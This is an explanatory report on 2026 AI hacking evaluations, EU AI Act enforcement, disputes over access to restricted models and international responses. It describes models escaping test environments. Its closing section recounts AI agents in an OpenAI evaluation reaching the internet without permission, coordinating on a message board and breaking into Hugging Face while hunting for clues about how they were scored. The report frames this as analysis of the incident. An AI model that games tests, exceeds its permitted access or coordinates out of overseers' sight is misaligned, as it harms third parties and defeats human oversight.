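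The testers used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which CAISI (2026) describes as a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target machine, while the strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3.

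These results are mixed on how long a restriction delays wider access to a model's capabilities. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in tests published in April, and about three months later an open-weight model also completed it, though much less reliably. Khanna's letter put the general lag at three to six months for Chinese models, while other estimates run to about a year for open-weight models. On hacking tasks, AISI found that open-weight models trailed by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. But Kimi K3 was far behind at writing exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview had stood out. The testers also had few results and based Kimi K3's overall score on ExploitBench alone.

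For a defender, the practical gap between the American models and Kimi K3 may be smaller than the gap in their scores. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers cannot switch them off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network.

The two governments could use the assessment to warn defenders but could not delay the release, because neither had authority over Moonshot. The company later published the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. According to Khanna's letter, a researcher reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

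### Zero Energy

By December, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has defences such as encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines, and the designers did not plant a route through it. The model starts without any login details and has to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems.

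Designing, building and securing the range took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two had done so.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and that a technical fault ended another. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed theories about how the defences worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their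 own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the testers accidentally made the task easier by misconfiguring a router. The models could disguise their connections as internal traffic, so they did not have to break in through the company's outward-facing machines first. The results therefore apply mainly to an attacker who already has access to the company's internal network. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. Unlike most real companies, the simulated one used no cloud services. Other choices probably held the models back, since AISI thought larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve their performance.

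The NCSC acknowledged these limits but still called the result a significant step up. It told organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to take old systems offline. This was advice, much like the letters British authorities had sent after Mythos Preview.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back in June, failed Zero Energy every time. By the time AISI published its results, the two stronger Astra models were already available to the public with safeguards. The June request may have been sensible, because officials had to judge Sol against the models and defences of the time. But without a published standard for comparing successive models, the request had limited value as a precedent. AISI expects that open-weight models could have similar hacking abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's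 toughest cyber test*, and a government cannot approve the customers of those models one by one.

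## The EU AI Act: a law already in force when the models arrived

CAISI and AISI depend on developers' cooperation, but the European Union already had a binding law on frontier models when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its AI Act, which dates from June 2024, has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out between those two dates.

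The EU also amended the Act just before enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change either date for general-purpose models, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this grace period doesn't apply to models released in 2026.

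### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold as technology develops.

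Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must publish a list of the models in this group. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, has a classified threshold and no appeal.

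The Act also covers more dangers than the American order, which covers only hacking. The Commission's list includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

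- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties, because the Act's partial exemption for open-source models does not cover them. The Act can therefore require a developer to test such a model before publishing its weights, whereas the American review framework reportedly leaves out open models.

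The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition could leave out some alarming events. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Unless the package led to one of the listed harms, the upload would not meet the Act's definition.

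Article 55 is only a few lines long, so developers rely on a Code of Practice for the detail. Independent experts drew it up, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

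Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticises both the Act and the guidance for telling companies to reduce risks without specifying by how much or how to measure the reduction. This is the most important weakness in the rules. Vague duties are flexible, but one developer could restrict a model with strong hacking skills while another sold a similar model to everyone, and both could claim they had reduced the risk enough.

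### What the Commission can do

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce these rules and must entrust the work to the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

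Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Requests of this second kind must be "necessary and appropriate", but the text does not require a prior evaluation.

Although the Act calls these steps requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access or giving misleading information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the US export-control order in June. The European procedure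 is fairer, but the Commission has not yet used it to restrict a model, so nobody knows whether it could work in an emergency.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. These presumably include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For these systems, the office can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

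The Act does not require a licence to release a model. It also gives the Commission no role in choosing the first users of a restricted model, so a European hospital or bank that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing could not claim access under the Act.

### Did the Act apply to Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview almost certainly exceeded the computing threshold. The Act's drafters had also anticipated the risk from its hacking ability; according to GGI, a network of professional firms, the Act expressly mentions finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It is harder to say whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market. This matters because the duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market.

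Placing on the market means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A developer makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. The definition sets no minimum number of customers and does not require a public launch. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* lists the Commission's examples, which include access through an API or a cloud service. A release to a few selected customers can therefore qualify, even if they receive free credits, as Anthropic's did.

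The table applies these rules to several ways in which the model could have reached Europe.

| Situation | Has the developer placed the model on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Only organisations outside the EU have access, and their terms exclude use there | Probably not |
| One company in the EU gets API access, even without paying | Probably yes |
| An EU agency gets access only to test the model | Doubtful, because the supply may not be commercial |
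| The developer uses the model internally for work that is essential to a service it sells in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| The developer sells a public version of the same model in the EU with stronger safeguards | Yes |

The fourth row could matter a great deal for restricted models, because a developer may use a model in its own business long before selling it. The *General FAQ* confirms that the European Commission's guidelines cover this internal use, as well as use that affects people's rights in the EU. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and a court might read the Act more narrowly.

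The first row may have applied to Mythos Preview in April. The named launch partners were mostly American, although many have offices and staff in Europe. The June expansion makes it more likely that an EU company has access, but Anthropic has not named most of the participants. Public information therefore does not establish when, or whether, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on the EU market.

CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* argues that Anthropic could probably have relied on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That argument is weak if any EU company had access, because the exemption ends once the developer places the model on the market. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Glasswing partners were using the model to find flaws in software that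 people depend on.

Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the Act could apply to an AI system used only inside a foreign company if people in the EU use its output. A security patch written by Mythos Preview and installed in Germany might be an example. But the Act's provision on output applies to AI systems, while the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models. Even if Apollo Research is right, that provision would not clearly have required Anthropic to notify the Commission or report incidents.

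If a European company had access in April, all the duties in Articles 53 to 55 applied to Anthropic immediately. It would have had to notify the Commission, document and evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it. The restriction to trusted partners could have counted as reducing risk, while the break-in by forum users would have raised questions about security. Until August, though, the Commission could not demand answers or impose a fine.

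Whether the Act applied was clearer for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was public, and its worldwide release and shutdown suggest that people in the EU could use it. If they could, Anthropic had placed the underlying model on the EU market and could hardly argue that the Act did not apply because Mythos 5 was restricted.

### Five months of talks over access

Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, and the AI Office was already talking to the company under the Code when Mythos Preview appeared. The Commission would not say whether those talks covered the model or whether the Commission had access to it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Germany's cybersecurity agency had learned how the model worked but could not test it. Britain's AISI had already tested the model, although Britain had no comparable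 law.

By May, the Commission had been asking Anthropic for access to Mythos for weeks without success. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the AI Office and to European businesses and governments. Anthropic turned down an invitation to a hearing in the European Parliament, citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

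Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to meet Anthropic. A few days later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. The US then imposed its export-control order, which Commerce withdrew on 30 June. On 1 July, the Commission said the offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

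ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and more than three months after the offer. Techzine reports that the access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

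The Next Web treats this as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, but the access was voluntary, and the Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic. ENISA also does not enforce the Act's rules on models. As a Glasswing member, it would presumably use the model to help protect European networks, whereas an Article 92 evaluation would test whether Anthropic had met its legal duties. There is no public sign that the AI Office has carried out such an evaluation or obtained Mythos for itself.

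### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can also draw on the 60-member scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that the Commission opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

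The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since the 29th was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office.

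According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, including protection against attack, independent testing and monitoring after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the questions were about safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean it suspects a breach.

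On 11 September, Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face in July. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules by early December.

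### Was the European response faster or more consistent?

The Act did not speed up Europe's access to restricted models. AISI tested Mythos Preview within days of the announcement, while ENISA waited five months for a Mythos model. The American export-control order, which no European law could have prevented, caused part of that delay. The Act's timetable also contributed, because the Commission had no power in the spring to demand access.

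OpenAI had offered the Commission its cyber model in May, three months before it faced any risk of a fine, so GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily show that things sped up once the powers began. The two companies differed in September much as they had in May, which suggests that their own policies and American restrictions mattered more than the Act.

The claim about consistency is stronger. The Act's threshold and duties are public and were in place before any of the disputed models existed. The same rules apply to American, Chinese and European developers, and the AI Office questioned many companies at once. The US government published no standard for deciding why it sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request.

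So far, however, the Commission has been consistent mainly in asking questions. It has not had to decide whether two models with similar hacking capabilities need similar limits, and the Act gives it no measure for deciding this. A better test of its consistency will come when the AI Office objects to one developer's safeguards and has to explain why it accepts another's.

### Does the law keep advanced models out of Europe?

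The Act plausibly gives developers a reason to keep restricted models out of the EU. A developer can avoid the duties in Article 55 by not offering a model there, and a limited release makes this easier because the developer gives up only a few customers. PPC Land notes that responsibility can also shift when a developer explicitly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product there. Mythos Preview went mainly to American companies, which is consistent with this argument.

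But the timing does not fit the idea that Anthropic wanted to stay out of the Act's reach. Anthropic offered ENISA access around 1 June, when the Commission was about to gain the power to fine the company, and handed over the model after that power had taken effect. It had also signed the Code of Practice and released Fable 5 to the public.

American policy is a better-documented cause. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, which covers the Commission's efforts to get access for European firms, mentions that US officials opposed wider distribution. In June, the export-control order cut off foreign users everywhere, including in countries with no AI law. Governments outside the EU also struggled to get access to Mythos.

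Nothing public shows that Anthropic held Mythos back because of the Act. OpenAI offered European organisations its most permissive cyber model under the same law, which also suggests that the Act was not the reason. The Act may still have small effects that are hard to see from outside, such as a launch delayed by a few weeks in Europe or a trial that excludes European customers.

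## Governments that depend on foreign models

ENISA waited five months for a Mythos model, even with the EU's backing. Most other governments have neither a frontier developer at home nor a law like the AI Act. According to think-tank figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's computing capacity for frontier AI, and all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models are American or Chinese. Almost everyone else uses these models through APIs and cloud services, so foreign companies and governments can end their access.

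### Asking for Mythos Preview in the spring

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, complained early about restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos. Its president, Joachim Nagel, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access to such technology, partly to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A week later his colleague Theurer called for Europe to request access officially. He explained that banks understood the threat but could not test which vulnerabilities the model would find, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

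As of 13 May, euro-area banks still had no access to Mythos Preview. Frank Elderson, a senior bank supervisor at the European Central Bank, said in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026) that this was no excuse for inaction. He told banks to use the AI tools they already had to search for flaws, and to fix even minor ones immediately, because the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. On 7 July the ECB gave banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks. The US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer line, as Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

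In Britain, AISI tested the model within days of its announcement, but banks still had no access in late May. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said Anthropic was willing to offer a trial and that the US administration seemed to be causing the delay, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. The White House had objected to a wider release in April, which fits his account. The British government learned from AISI's tests how dangerous the model was, but the tests did not find the flaws in any bank's own software.

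Japan got further by negotiating directly with Washington. On 12 May, Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo, who promised the Japanese government and trusted financial institutions access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks. A source told Reuters that the institutions would include the megabanks, Japan's largest banking groups (The Star, *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026). Katayama also announced a working group of 36 organisations, including banks and the Bank of Japan (Okasaka, *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*, 2026).

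On 29 May, OpenAI told Katayama that it would give certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, in coordination with the US government, according to the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). Access to Mythos Preview followed on 2 June, as part of Anthropic's expansion to 150 more organisations.

Access was still arranged ad hoc. In a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency, Katayama declined to name the banks or say how many there were, because their contracts are private, but thanked the American side for honouring a commitment between the two finance ministries. In May she had said she believed there was some threshold of trustworthiness for getting access but did not know the details. A country without Japan's ties to the US Treasury would have had no published procedure to follow.

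### What they lost in June

The export-control order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, so at first foreigners and Americans were affected equally. Foreigners fared worse once governments and companies began asking for exemptions. The British government spent the weekend lobbying for one, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of getting it, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again.

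The Next Web also says that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work. But the model had been available for only three days, so few can have depended on it heavily. The order also did not cover Anthropic's older models. The precedent worried foreign leaders more than the immediate loss. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify", as quoted in Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026).

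Japan lost little immediately because it was still setting up its testing environment. The order named Mythos 5, not the Mythos Preview that Japan had received, and Katayama's remarks leave it unclear whether Japan's access stopped. According to Japan's Financial Services Agency, she told reporters on 16 June that Washington had not yet given a precise official explanation. She worried most that three days of worldwide release might already have helped attackers. Japan's trial with a second company, evidently OpenAI, continued.

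After the controls ended, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to give AISI the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had access. If the report is right, Britain's testing institute, though well funded, still depends on each developer's willingness to give it access.

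### Access as part of national defence

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue in *Sovereign by necessity?*, written in August, that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the country supplying the models can withdraw that access.

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In tests that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026, one full attempt at a simulated corporate break-in cost about £65. A shortage of skilled people used to limit the number of attacks, and cheap models weaken that limit. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but only if they have access to them.

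The June order showed that a government can cut off a model within days, without notice and usually without a remedy under the customer's contract. A cutoff would hurt attackers less than defenders, because attackers can use open-weight models, jailbreak closed ones or sign up for ordinary commercial accounts. The supplier could also restore access selectively and ask for concessions in return.

After June, it is hard to dispute that access can be revoked, but how much this weakens a country's defences is less certain. Mosk's study of early users of Mythos Preview did not clearly show that attackers exploited fewer flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins, so the danger of losing access lies mainly in the future. Their main example of an AI-run attack also comes from Anthropic's own account.

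One objection is that the June controls were an aberration, since they lasted only 18 days and American developers want foreign revenue. The researchers reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The request to OpenAI two weeks later supports their argument, although it was not an export control and also limited American customers.

### The remedies and what they cost

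A guarantee of access to foreign models costs dependent states the least money. Woodward and Rogoyski want these states to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance, exceptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. States make political concessions in return, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Guarantees are also hard to trust. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS navigation signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance between them.

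*Cut Off*, a May essay by Leicht, proposes that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. A company that broke the contract would lose power to an expensive data centre, so it would lobby hard against any order from Washington to cut off the host country. The host would have to pay for the energy subsidy, and the contract could not override an export-control order. Lobbying would also have come too late in June, when Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

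Domestic hosting means running models on computers inside the country, for government and critical infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Domestic hosting protects a country only if it holds the models' weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not share the weights of their best models. The hardware creates another dependency. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

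Training a frontier model domestically would cost far more. Projections for late 2027 range from one to three billion dollars per model, and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs another three to five billion. A single frontier training cluster also draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which uses about 5 megawatts. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, still plans to build a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Given these figures, their model is unlikely to match the leading American ones, but a weaker model under British control could still be useful for sensitive work.

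Open-weight models are the cheapest technical fallback. Adapting one to a national language or a special task costs less than ten million dollars. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Joint tests of Kimi K3 found that the best open-weight models are still behind on the hardest hacking tasks. The largest are also expensive to run, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

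Politics could also weaken this fallback. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. In July, a group representing 179 founders and companies protested in response to reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a separate statement supporting open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a download site or a hosted service. A stored copy would keep working if those sources became unavailable, but it would fall behind newer models.

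Countries can share the cost by pooling their capacity. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and to start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. The American company SpaceXAI has about 550,000 in one facility, Colossus 2. Europe would still import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity. Members would also have to agree in advance whose hospitals and banks would get computing capacity first in an emergency.

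The last remedy is ordinary security work, such as installing patches, protecting passwords and monitoring networks. Woodward and Rogoyski give no total cost, but think a country short of money would almost certainly get more protection per pound from this work than from training models. They wrote in August that AI did not yet give attackers a way into networks with sound basic security. That is less reassuring after AISI's December results, in which two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated network, although a setup error helped them. Patching also cannot fix a flaw that only the attacker has found.

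Using several suppliers would soften the effect of losing any one of them. The researchers suggest two, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model. Japan's second supplier was useful in June, but both suppliers were American and needed the US government's cooperation. That month, the US government also directed its own national security agencies to adapt models from diverse suppliers.

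For most countries, "sovereign AI" realistically means being able to run, test and replace models that somebody else has trained. That ability would have kept essential services running in June, but it would not have given British banks access to Mythos Preview in April. Governments will still have to negotiate for the best defensive tools. The United States may also lose customers if its restrictions are heavy-handed. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration had been trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI when it cut them off.

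### The G7, the Paris Call and the United Nations

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies joined them for a working lunch. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued there that sharing the best models was in both sides' "mutual interest" because American and European financial systems are interconnected, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

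G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The summit did not guarantee any country access. In their joint statement, the leaders only asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Euronews (2026) reported that the American cut-off was a major concern in the talks, but RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the order itself.

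French President Emmanuel Macron brought some of the same people together by video on 9 November. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed by the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations signed as well.

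ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in detail:

- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control.
- Signatories will publish test results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
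- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- Developers will disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts test their models, and create ways to shut the models down.
- Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

A shared collection of test results would help countries that cannot test models themselves. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and none of these commitments protects a country from losing access. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Britain and Japan did not sign either, though their leaders took part in the meeting,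 as did US Treasury Secretary Bessent. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight. Unlike the G7 or the Paris group, the UN includes nearly every country that depends on foreign models. But Guterres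 cannot make members negotiate, and his term ends in December, so his successor would have to pursue the plan.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. It is unclear from the announcement whether the standards will limit the publication of weights. If they do, countries that chose Chinese open-weight models in case Washington restricted access to American ones could keep the copies they have but might not get the next generation.

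## The Hugging Face break-in and the White House Accord

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The disputes over Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were about which outsiders could use a model, but this incident began during a company's own test.

### What the agents did

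OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Like AISI in its tests, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public models have. OpenAI's full account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release and that was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running Sol also took part.

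OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet without permission and set up a message board to share what they found. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

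Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had already worked out the hidden code but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked mainly to find clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on, although some refused to join.

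Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and later obtained some private data and passwords. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's security system raised an alert only on 19 July, the day agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI discovered its link to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced it the next day.

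Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, eight weeks before the announcement, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 5 July security staff responded to a related outage, but the leaders in charge did not know that agents were communicating on a message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

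### Why release rules missed it

The pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 could not have caught this, because OpenAI had no plans to give the research model to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol did go through government testing, and the day after its general release, agents found working Hugging Face credentials online.

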